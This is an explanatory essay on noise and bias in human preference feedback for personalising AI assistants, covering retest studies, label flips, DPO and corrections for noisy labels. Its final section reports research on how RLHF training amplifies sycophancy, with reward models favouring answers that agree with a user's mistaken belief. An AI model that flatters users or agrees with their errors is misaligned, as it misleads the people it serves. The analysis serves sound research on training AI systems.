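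Participants were twice as likely to spare the single mouse when the choice was hypothetical as when it was real. Their answers to trolley problems did not predict which of them would shock the mouse, though the answers did predict some of what participants thought and felt about the real decision.

The comparison between the two mouse dilemmas is more convincing because they differ only in whether the choice is real. The trolley answers had to predict behavior in a different situation, with different victims and a milder harm. Colman, Gold and Pulford note these differences in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* and add that earlier studies had already compared hypothetical and real trolley problems. Bialek rejects the broader conclusion that such dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. The gap between the question and the situation is much smaller for a manager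 judging a draft reply to an actual email than it was for Bostyn's participants.

Even two hypothetical questions can produce different answers. Tassy, Oullier and Mancini (2013), in *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked either whether an action was acceptable or whether they would do it. Participants' closeness to the potential victim influenced what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. People rating a draft to a friend may likewise give more weight to the friendship if they ask themselves "Would I say this?" than if they ask "Is this a good reply?"

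### When a wrong forecast still picks the right answer

A preference label records only which answer a person chose, so some forecasting errors do no harm. Suppose the manager forecasts, on a scale from 1 to 10, how satisfied she will be with each of two replies, and picks the one with the higher forecast:

| Pair | Reply | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Draft with a greeting | 9 | 6 | +3 |
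| Monday | Draft without a greeting | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Tuesday | Flattering answer | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Tuesday | Blunt answer | 7 | 6 | +1 |

If a user overestimates how much she will like each of two drafts by 3 points, the errors cancel when she compares them, and she still picks the draft that satisfies her more. Her choice is a correct preference label, although a developer who took her ratings at face value would overestimate her satisfaction.

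On Tuesday, her error depends on the kind of answer. She picks the flattering answer because she expects it to be 2 points better than the blunt one, but it turns out to be 1 point worse. If we treat these points as utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula, she will choose the flattering answer 88% of the time, while the same formula applied to her later satisfaction gives 27%. Collecting more of her choices would measure the 88% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 27%.

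In a third common form of the impact bias, people exaggerate a difference but get its direction right. The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points to their happiness over the first five years. Among people who had been through the decision, the difference was 0.53 points, too small to be statistically reliable in a sample of that size. Anyone choosing between the two outcomes based on the forecasts would still have picked tenure.

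People who overestimate how much they will like a feature can choose the wrong answer when two answers differ in more than one way. For example, a manager might compare a draft that opens warmly with one that gives the new delivery date in the first line. She expects the warm opening to add 3 points to her satisfaction and the date to add 2, but the opening adds only 1 and the date adds 2. She is right that she likes both features, but she chooses the wrong draft because she overestimates only the effect of the opening.

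Focalism could cause this, since people tend to overestimate the importance of whatever they are concentrating on. Seeing two drafts side by side draws her attention to their most obvious difference, which she may hardly notice once she has only one draft. The research on immune neglect and on generosity also suggests that her errors will depend on an answer's features. She would probably overestimate how much blunt criticism will upset her and how often she would write something kind. Both errors would lead her to choose gentler answers, the first when she judges what she wants to receive and the second when she judges what she would send.

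## How often people give the same answer twice

One way to check the manager's feedback without waiting to see how things turn out is to show her the same two drafts a few days later and see whether she picks the same one. Retest agreement is the share of questions a person answers the same way the second time. Survey researchers have measured it for at least 75 years and have argued for most of that time about why it is so low.

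### Answers with no opinion behind them

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examines the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse proposed that some people had a settled view, while others had no view and picked a side at random. Answers from people who hold no opinion are called non-attitudes.

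If Converse was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 had been guessing, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. Those who gave the same answer in 1956 and 1958 should include both people with stable opinions and guessers who picked the same side twice by luck. Answers to a question about the government's role in electric power and housing fit this pattern closely.

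People can also lack a ready-made answer but have something to base one on. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiment, in which many participants chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Ghafouri and colleagues describe such reversals as preferring A in a direct choice but giving B the higher number. Similarly, the manager might pick the curt draft when she sees both but score the warm one higher when she rates them separately.

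*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers a related explanation of unstable answers. People hold several considerations that point in different directions, and they answer from whichever ones are on their mind. The manager may value a supplier's long loyalty and resent its late deliveries. Her rating of a warm reply could then depend on which she thought of first.

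### A greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored AI answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that compares the meaning of texts to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

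In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (36%). In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in the main analysis (20%), but a check on a much larger pool found 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The higher figure may well overstate the problem, because two PRISM ratings can share a prompt but concern different models' answers, which a careful person might score differently. Even in the main analysis, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs were ratings of the same answer.

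Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed these down to 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

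The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. They had selected all 44 because the scores disagreed, and they acknowledge that such a sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They also relied on their own view of what people could plausibly care about when classifying the cases. A rater might have had a reason for scoring the greeting differently each time, such as how it compared with the other models' replies. If so, the varying scores would do little harm to training that uses only which answer the person preferred.

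The PluriHarms data include three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons of one person's scores for the two wordings, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

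The averages show two kinds of error. For a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average rating was almost the same for both wordings (48.2 and 49.3). The differences ran in both directions and canceled out, as random error does. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed. If the two requests are equivalent, that is a systematic error, and collecting more ratings of either version would not remove it. But only one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

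### Were the raters paying attention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people click carelessly when they have hundreds of ratings to give. They report that inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. Inconsistency also depended on the wording and the type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain. Less consistent raters judged content to be less harmful, by 13 points on average, whereas purely random clicking would not favor leniency.

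These replies make it unlikely that inattention explains everything, but they don't rule it out in any particular case. Someone can pass an attention check and still rate a greeting without thinking, because a greeting seems unimportant.

Stronger evidence comes from surveys that repeat a question within minutes. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies in which people choose between two options described by a list of features, such as two political candidates. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. Those who had passed an attention check made the same choice only 77% of the time on average. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the paper's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

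When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after about a week, people gave the same answer to questions about their party and policy views 87% to 97% of the time, but made the same choice between candidates 79.5% of the time. Comparing two email drafts is more like choosing between candidates, since each draft has several features and the one with the better tone may be less clear.

### Ten people, three days later

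*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with personalized AI answers. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One answer used a profile of their life and preferences, and the other did not. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same.

Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The last column of the table gives the error rate each result implies, under assumptions explained below.

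| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

To get from agreement to an error rate, suppose that a person really prefers one answer in each pair but picks the other with probability e. Their two choices match if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². Adding these gives:

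agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If agreement is 0.68, then e(1 − e) = 0.16, so e = 0.2, and about one label in five would be wrong. (The equation also allows e = 0.8, but that would mean people usually pick the answer they like less.) This error rate is lower than the 32% of comparisons in which people changed their answer, because a mistake in either session alone causes a mismatch.

The calculation assumes that people have a stable preference about every pair, that the error rate is the same for all pairs, and that a mistake in the first session does not make the same mistake more likely in the second. The table gives reason to doubt that the error rates are equal. The calculation also treats every mismatch as a reversal, although some people may have moved only from "slightly better" to "about the same".

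The sample is also small. If all 75 comparisons were independent, agreement between 57% and 79% would be plausible, which corresponds to error rates from about 0.31 down to 0.12. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Strong preferences are probably more stable than weak ones, but the difference in the table is small enough to be chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

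### What else could produce 68%

Converse's explanation also fits the 68% figure. If people had a settled preference in 36% of the pairs and chose at random between the two answers in the other 64%, they would agree with themselves on all of the settled pairs and half of the others, or 68% in total.

The difference matters to a developer considering asking the manager the same question several times. If the manager has a preference about every pair but makes mistakes 20% of the time, taking the majority of three answers would raise the share of correct labels from 80% to about 90%. If she is choosing at random for 64% of the pairs, the majority answer for those pairs is still random.

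Three answers per pair would not be enough to tell the two explanations apart, because both predict that all three will match in 52% of the pairs. With four answers, the predictions differ, and her answers would split two against two in 15% of the pairs if she makes occasional mistakes, but in 24% if she often tosses a coin. Political scientists had a similar problem. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (2017) notes that the dispute between Converse's explanation and measurement error lasted so long partly because researchers relied on surveys with only three interviews per person.

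Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither explanation is enough. In 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when the same question appeared twice, usually only moments apart. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey did not make a statistically significant difference, and neither did placing the same question before both versions so that people would have similar considerations in mind. Jenke and King also think people have real preferences on major issues, because decades of survey research have found consistent patterns in their answers.

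They attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told people only that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. People then voted for four offices. The best strategy was to choose A every time, but 45% mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did. This shows that people can know which option is the better bet and still not choose it every time. It doesn't prove that their choices were random, because some may have split their votes deliberately, as investors spread their money.

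Jenke and King use the same formula as Clayton and colleagues, but replace the error rate with the probability of choosing an option. Someone who picks the warm draft 80% of the time will give the same answer in 68% of retests, whether or not we call the other 20% mistakes. If she sometimes picks the curt draft because she only mildly prefers the warm one, those choices are useful information, and the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for them.

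### Dividing by a person's own consistency

If people don't always repeat their own answers, it seems unfair to expect a model that imitates them to match every answer. Park and colleagues therefore had their participants retake the survey after two weeks. In an earlier version of the study, they divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency across the two surveys and reported 85% for simulations based on interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this did not mean the model got 85% of the answers right.

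The latest version uses a newer model and adds simulations that combine each person's interview with their answers to other survey questions. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, and the combined simulation matched 72.8%. By this measure, the simulation did about 92% as well as the participants themselves (72.8/79.5).

The same calculation makes much weaker methods look good. The last column of the table instead gives each method's gain over always guessing the most common answer, as a share of the gain needed to reach 79.5%.

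| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Guessing the most common answer still scores 75% after the division, even though it uses no information about the individual. The last column is more informative for a developer who wants to know how much a model has learned about one person.

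A model can also score above 100% after the division. Suppose again that people choose between two answers and make independent mistakes 20% of the time. A model that always predicted their real preferences would match 80% of their choices, but they would repeat only 68% of their own choices because they can make mistakes in both sessions. Dividing 80 by 68 gives about 118%.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's "much better" choices, nearly the same as the 73.9% that the ten returning participants repeated. The model could still improve, because the repeat rate implies that people choose against their real preference about 15% of the time. A model that always predicted their real preferences would have matched about 85% of their choices.

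### What a retest can't catch

Jenke and King point out that a retest measures inconsistency properly only if nothing relevant has changed and people don't remember the first question. A longer wait makes people more likely to forget the question but also gives them more time to change their minds. Park and colleagues chose a two-week gap because few of the attitudes in their survey should change that quickly. On 108 of 131 questions, their participants were more consistent than people in an earlier study whose interviews were two years apart.

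The people who return may also be more consistent than those who drop out. According to the recruitment firm, about 72% of the people who completed the first part of Park's study completed the second. The three-day retest of AI answers covered only ten people from a study whose main analysis included 87.

Even two or three days can be long enough for a real change of mind. Suppose the manager approves a warm reply to a supplier on Monday, learns on Wednesday that another delivery is late, and rejects the same reply on Thursday. Both answers may have been right when she gave them, but a retest counts them as inconsistent. If the developer averages them, the assistant will learn a lukewarm tone that she didn't want on either day. Asking her a third time would help, because her new answer should usually match the second if she has changed her mind, but will match the first just as often if she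 was answering at random.

Repeating a question does not reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. Clayton and colleagues swapped left and right in the second version of each choice, so anyone who always picked the left option would have appeared inconsistent. If they had kept the same layout, that person would have looked perfectly reliable. A retest can expose an influence only if it changes between the two occasions, and how people see themselves may change very little. In Park's study, people's scores on a personality questionnaire taken two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.95, yet Vazire's research suggests that people misjudge some of their own traits.

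People's behavior can also be stable without matching what they say about themselves. Park's participants played games in which they could keep money or share it, and their choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90. But simulations based on interviews and surveys tracked these choices less closely (0.45 to 0.50) than simulations based on demographic facts (0.56), partly because the models' choices were more selfish and rational than people's. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

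## How errors in feedback enter a trained model

If the manager sometimes clicks on the wrong draft by accident, her assistant learns less about her, but collecting more of her choices makes up for this. More choices don't help if she always overrates the same kind of draft, because the assistant learns something false about her and each repetition reinforces it.

### Random flips

Suppose the manager would pick a warm draft over a curt one with probability p, but some of her clicks go the wrong way because she misreads a draft or hits the wrong button. Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that a click goes wrong, and assume it is the same for every pair. The records will then show her picking the warm draft at a rate of

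q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The term (1 − ε)p covers the times she wanted the warm draft and clicked on it, and ε(1 − p) covers the times she wanted the curt one but clicked on the warm one. Their sum is q, so if p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, then q = 0.68.

From these records, a reward model learns a utility gap of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. Without the flips, it would have learned ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The warm draft still gets the higher utility, because flips pull the rate toward 0.5 but can't push it past that unless more than half of her clicks are flipped. With enough data, the model would rank her drafts correctly but underestimate how strong her preference is.

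Underestimating the utility gap between two drafts does no harm if the assistant only has to pick the better one. It matters more when developers train the assistant itself, because they usually penalize it for moving away from the original model. A smaller estimated gap then produces a smaller change in how the assistant writes.

### Fifty labels from one person

Flips also reduce the information in each label. Fisher information determines how precisely a given number of observations can estimate an unknown quantity. When the manager is nearly indifferent between two drafts, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much Fisher information about the utility gap as a clean one. At ε = 0.2 that factor is 0.36, so 50 labels provide about as much information as 18 clean ones. The loss is greater for clearer preferences, and at p = 0.8 the 50 labels provide only as much as about 13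 clean ones.

A large pooled dataset can still be useful despite this loss. HH-RLHF, the public collection of judgments that Wu used to train reward models, has 160,800 training pairs. If each were worth 36% of a clean pair, together they would still be worth about 58,000 clean pairs.

A single user provides too few labels for random errors to average out. Suppose the manager prefers warm drafts 60% of the time. The chance that 50 error-free labels would favor curt drafts is about 8%, and it rises to about 20% if 20% of the labels are flipped. With 5,000 labels, the chance would be negligible in both cases.

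Many users give very little feedback. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, and the remaining 1,287 still averaged only six each. They argue that fitting separate parameters to each person's few choices leads to overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of those choices instead of the person's general preferences. Most of the personalized reward models they tested on PRISM did no better than a single model trained on everyone's labels.

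*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements a user's few labels by having the reward model label answers the user never judged, then training on those as well. If flipped labels have already misled the model, the labels it adds could repeat the mistake.

### Noise the formula already covers

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with p = 0.8 picks the less favored draft one time in five without making a mistake, so a choice against someone's usual preference isn't necessarily a flip. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that drew 300,000 labels from this formula, and 33.6% of them favored the option with lower utility.

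In the retest of personalized AI answers, people repeated 68% of their choices. Slips 20% of the time could explain that figure, and so could mild preferences that lead people to pick their favorite 80% of the time. An estimate that includes both at these rates would count the same variation twice and predict only about 56% agreement.

A developer who corrects for flips that never happened will exaggerate a person's preferences. Suppose the manager picks the warm draft 68% of the time and none of those choices are flipped. Correcting for a 20% flip rate gives p = (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, which nearly doubles the estimated utility gap. If she had picked it 85% of the time, the same correction would give 1.08, which isn't a valid probability.

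It is easy to make this mistake when reading published estimates of noise. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of SHP's 355,456 labels were random flips, the whole dataset would carry about as much information on close calls as 570 clean labels. More likely, many of the flagged labels record close calls, where either choice is reasonable.

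Obvious choices give a better estimate of the flip rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. They used the Bradley–Terry formula but added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make occasional errors even when one clip is far better. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the flip rate is 5%. For a utility gap of 5, the plain formula predicts that people pick the worse clip 0.7% of the time, and the adjusted one predicts 5.6%. Near a tie, the two predictions are almost the same.

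Simulations can separate the two sources of noise. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes simulated users whose labels come from the Bradley–Terry formula and then flip with a separate, fixed probability. With a real user, a developer sees only the final click, not which source of noise affected it.

### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose the manager's clicks all go where she intends, but she overrates flattery. Let u be an answer's real utility to her and b the amount by which she overrates it when she compares drafts. Her choices then follow

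P(A preferred to B) = σ((u_A + b_A) − (u_B + b_B))

A reward model trained on a user's choices learns u + b, where u is how well a reply serves her and b is the bias in her judgment of it. If a blunt reply has u = 1.0 and b = 0, and a flattering one has u = 0.5 and b = 0.8, their totals are 1.0 and 1.3. If she judged only by u, she would choose the blunt reply 62% of the time, but her labels favor the flattering one 57% of the time.

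More labels make this worse. With 50 comparisons, the blunt reply still has about a 14% chance of coming out ahead by luck. With 500, that chance is below 0.1%, and the model assigns near certainty to the wrong answer.

As with her forecasts, the errors would cancel if she overrated both replies equally, but the biases described earlier tend to favor gentler, more flattering answers.

A developer can't detect the problem from the manager's labels either, because another manager who actually valued the flattering reply at 1.3 would produce the same pattern of clicks. If the developer sets aside some of the labels to test the reward model, it will predict them well because they contain the same bias.

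Even a small bias in raters' preferences can have a large effect on behavior. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the raters' state while they work raises the probability of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53. That turns a tie into a utility gap of about 0.12. A system that always returns the higher-scoring answer will now return the favored one every time.

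*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared the two kinds of error in simulated ratings. Its models combined several judges' scores to predict a person's rating. With random noise in 30% of the training ratings, the models still explained more than half of the variation in people's ratings. Shifting ratings up or down by a constant amount did more damage, as did squeezing them into a narrower range. With these errors in half of the ratings, the models explained less than 40% of the variation. Because the two results involve different shares of altered ratings, they don't show how much more damage the shifts and squeezing did.

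### Personal and shared biases

The manager may share part of her bias with most people. If she overrates flattery by 0.8 and people on average overrate it by 0.6, the remaining 0.2 is her own. In a model trained on feedback from thousands of people, personal deviations in opposite directions largely cancel out, but the shared 0.6 remains no matter how many people contribute.

Training on her labels alone keeps both the random error and her personal bias. Combining her labels with other people's reduces the random error and can dilute her personal bias, but it brings in the bias those people share. For example, Cai and colleagues' method builds each user's reward model from base functions learned from many users. If those functions favor flattery, they could pass that bias on to a user who doesn't share it.

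*BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a way to remove such biases during training. One version models the effect of a feature, such as length or formatting, on judgments as a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. Its tests on real data use 30,847 judgments by 227 identified annotators, with four annotators judging each pair of answers. Having several people judge the same pair makes it possible to separate their biases from differences between the answers. A personal assistant usually lacks this overlap, because only the manager judges the drafts it writes for her.

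It is also hard to decide what counts as a bias. One annotator's extra liking for long answers may be a nuisance to subtract when training a general-purpose model, but it may be what the developer hopes to learn when training that annotator's own assistant. Statistical methods can separate the preferences annotators share from those specific to one person, but they can't determine whether a preference is a real taste or an error.

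### Where a wrong label acts

Many developers now train a language model on preference labels directly, without a separate reward model. The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each label, training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with the label:

L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

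Here y_w is the answer labeled as preferred and y_l is the other one. π(y) is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the original model. The number β controls how close training keeps the new model to the original. Each term of the form β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] replaces a utility in the Bradley–Terry formula, so an answer scores well if training has made it more probable.

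Reducing the loss makes y_w more probable and y_l less probable. A flipped label swaps the two, so training raises the probability of the draft the manager liked less.

Each label pushes the model toward the labeled preference with a strength proportional to 1 − s, where s is the probability the model currently gives that preference. The push is therefore strongest when the model's prediction differs most from the label. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also gives extra weight to wrong labels.

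Suppose the manager always prefers the warm draft, but one label in five is flipped. At the start, the model has no preference (s = 0.5), so every label has equal weight. As it learns, the correct labels lose weight and the flipped ones gain it. When the model gives her real preference a probability of 0.8, four correct labels with a weight of 0.2 each cancel out one flipped label with a weight of 0.8. The probability therefore never rises above 0.8, even though she always has that preference. This is the same shrinkage described earlier.

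Correct labels can offset a flipped one only if they cover similar drafts. Pan and colleagues warn that reward models tend to memorize noise instead of learning the pattern behind the preferences. If one person has given only a few labels, there may be none that offset a flipped label about an unusual request.

### Training on swapped labels

Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model in the same study that swapped annotators' choices. He swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's training pairs, trained two models of different sizes on each version, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

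One measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. By Wu's estimate, it took 16.3% of swapped labels to halve the margin for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for the larger one (2 billion). Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranked in the same order as the annotators, fell much less:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, smaller model (percentage points) |
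|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu considers this dangerous because developers who track only accuracy would not notice that the margin had collapsed. But much of this pattern follows from the algebra of random flips. Flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, so a measure that depends only on order, such as accuracy, should barely change until the flip rate nears 50%.

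With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels, although accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. Roughly 12% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. A user might well notice if their assistant reversed one ranking in five, even if average accuracy hardly changed.

Swapping half of the labels removed all information about preferences from the data, but the model's scores still tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). A developer could mistake this for a real preference for long answers.

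Wu also found that swapping the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping those on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people miss swaps more often when they are less sure of a choice. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas someone who can't tell two drafts apart gets about half of such labels wrong. The test is therefore much harsher than ordinary carelessness on close pairs, and more like a systematic error confined to them.

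Wu tested how reward models trained on swapped labels affect the answers users get. He used best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. He generated 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts and graded the selected answers with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. When that same model made the selections, choosing among more candidates raised the grade by up to 0.335 points. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. For every model trained on swapped labels, the scores it gave its own selections still rose with N, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

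These experiments show how a reward model responds to wrong labels, but they are only a rough guide to personalized training. Wu's swaps were artificial, and his data came from many annotators judging general conversations. With 50 labels from one person, errors would have far less chance to average out. The grader was also a reward model rather than a person. It had been trained on HH-RLHF's imperfect labels, and in the clean condition it was in effect grading its own choices.

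Wu estimates from the 63% agreement between annotators and researchers that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong before he swapped any. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate and all disagreement came from those errors, the rate would be closer to 25%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes, so both figures are uncertain.

### Correcting for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can undo its average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss with

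L_robust = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary loss for the label in the records, and L′ is the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the model gives the correct label for a pair a probability of about 37%, so that label has a loss of 1 and the opposite label has a loss of 0.46. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss is 1.18 if the record is correct and 0.28 if it is flipped. Since 80% of records are correct, the average is 0.8 × 1.18 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 1, the same as with clean labels.

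This restores the size of the utility gap but not the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, at a flip rate of ε, their method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a language model to finish movie reviews positively and flipped 40% of its preference labels. A separate program scored the reviews. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels averaged 0.88. Conservative DPO, an older correction that adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. They knew the flip rate because they had flipped the labels. With real data, they suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out labels.

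Their method also assumes that every label is equally likely to be a flip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate group of bad ones. The rate can also differ between kinds of pairs, which can distort what a model learns even if the flips have no direction. Suppose the manager's real utility gap is 1.39 for warmth and 1.0 for brevity, but she mislabels 20% of the pairs that differ in warmth and 5% of those that differ in length. The fitted gaps are 0.75 for warmth and 0.89 for brevity, so the model gives more weight to brevity even though she cares more about warmth.

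*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a separate flip rate for each pair of answers, which is the probability that the pair's label was reversed. It models each label as a Bradley–Terry choice that may then be flipped, and predicts the chance of a flip from the answers' length, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. Training alternates between improving the language model and improving these estimates. A label with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect, and above 0.5 the method treats it as a preference for the other answer.

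The table gives the results of one of their tests, as the percentage of unaltered test pairs that each method ranked correctly:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Flip rate estimated for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

At a 40% flip rate, robust DPO did worse than no correction at all, which shows that assuming a uniform flip rate can make results worse when errors follow a pattern. But the test favored the new method, because the researchers chose which labels to flip with a formula based on the same kinds of features that the method uses to find flips. Real mistakes may depend on things that no one measured, such as the manager's mood.

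The mathematical guarantees have a similar gap. One proof shows that the method recovers the right preferences if its flip rates are accurate, and another shows that it finds the right flip rates if its preference estimates are accurate. In practice, it has to learn both from the same labels, and a 68% choice rate could mean a strong preference with many flips or a mild preference with none.

Pan and colleagues instead have training ignore a fixed share of the ratings, those that fit worst with the ratings of similar texts. This assumes that similar answers deserve similar ratings, which is reasonable for a large pool of annotators. With a single user, the method risks discarding the exceptions that make her different, such as always writing at length to one supplier.

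None of these methods would correct for the manager's weakness for flattery, because they all rely on finding labels that seem out of place, and hers are consistent. The method with a separate rate for each pair comes closest, since it can reverse a label. But it would have to treat about 80% of her choices between blunt and flattering replies as mistakes, and nothing in the labels supports doing so.

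### From a slight lean to a habit

Training can also make a bias stronger than it was in the labels. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main result applies to any trait an answer can have.

In an idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(kr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward score and k measures how hard developers push the model toward high scores. A trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with e^(kr) among the original model's answers.

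The manager's flattering reply scored 1.3 and the blunt one 1.0, a gap of 0.3. Suppose the original model flatters her in 30% of its replies and the rest are blunt. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.3k):

| Strength of training (k) | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 90% |

The user chose the flattering reply in only 57% of comparisons, but an assistant trained hard on those choices flatters her 90% of the time. If the original model had almost never flattered anyone, the same preference would have had little effect at first, because this kind of training can only favor answers the model already gives.

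Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. The gap depends on the average of ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when most people prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The average is slightly negative, so the reward model will favor corrections overall.

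One experiment measured how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. Each prompt was a factual question in which the user either offered a wrong guess or challenged a first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, made agreement more common on those prompts as N grew and less common on the others. Selecting more strongly for high scores is therefore harmful only where the reward model already favors agreement.

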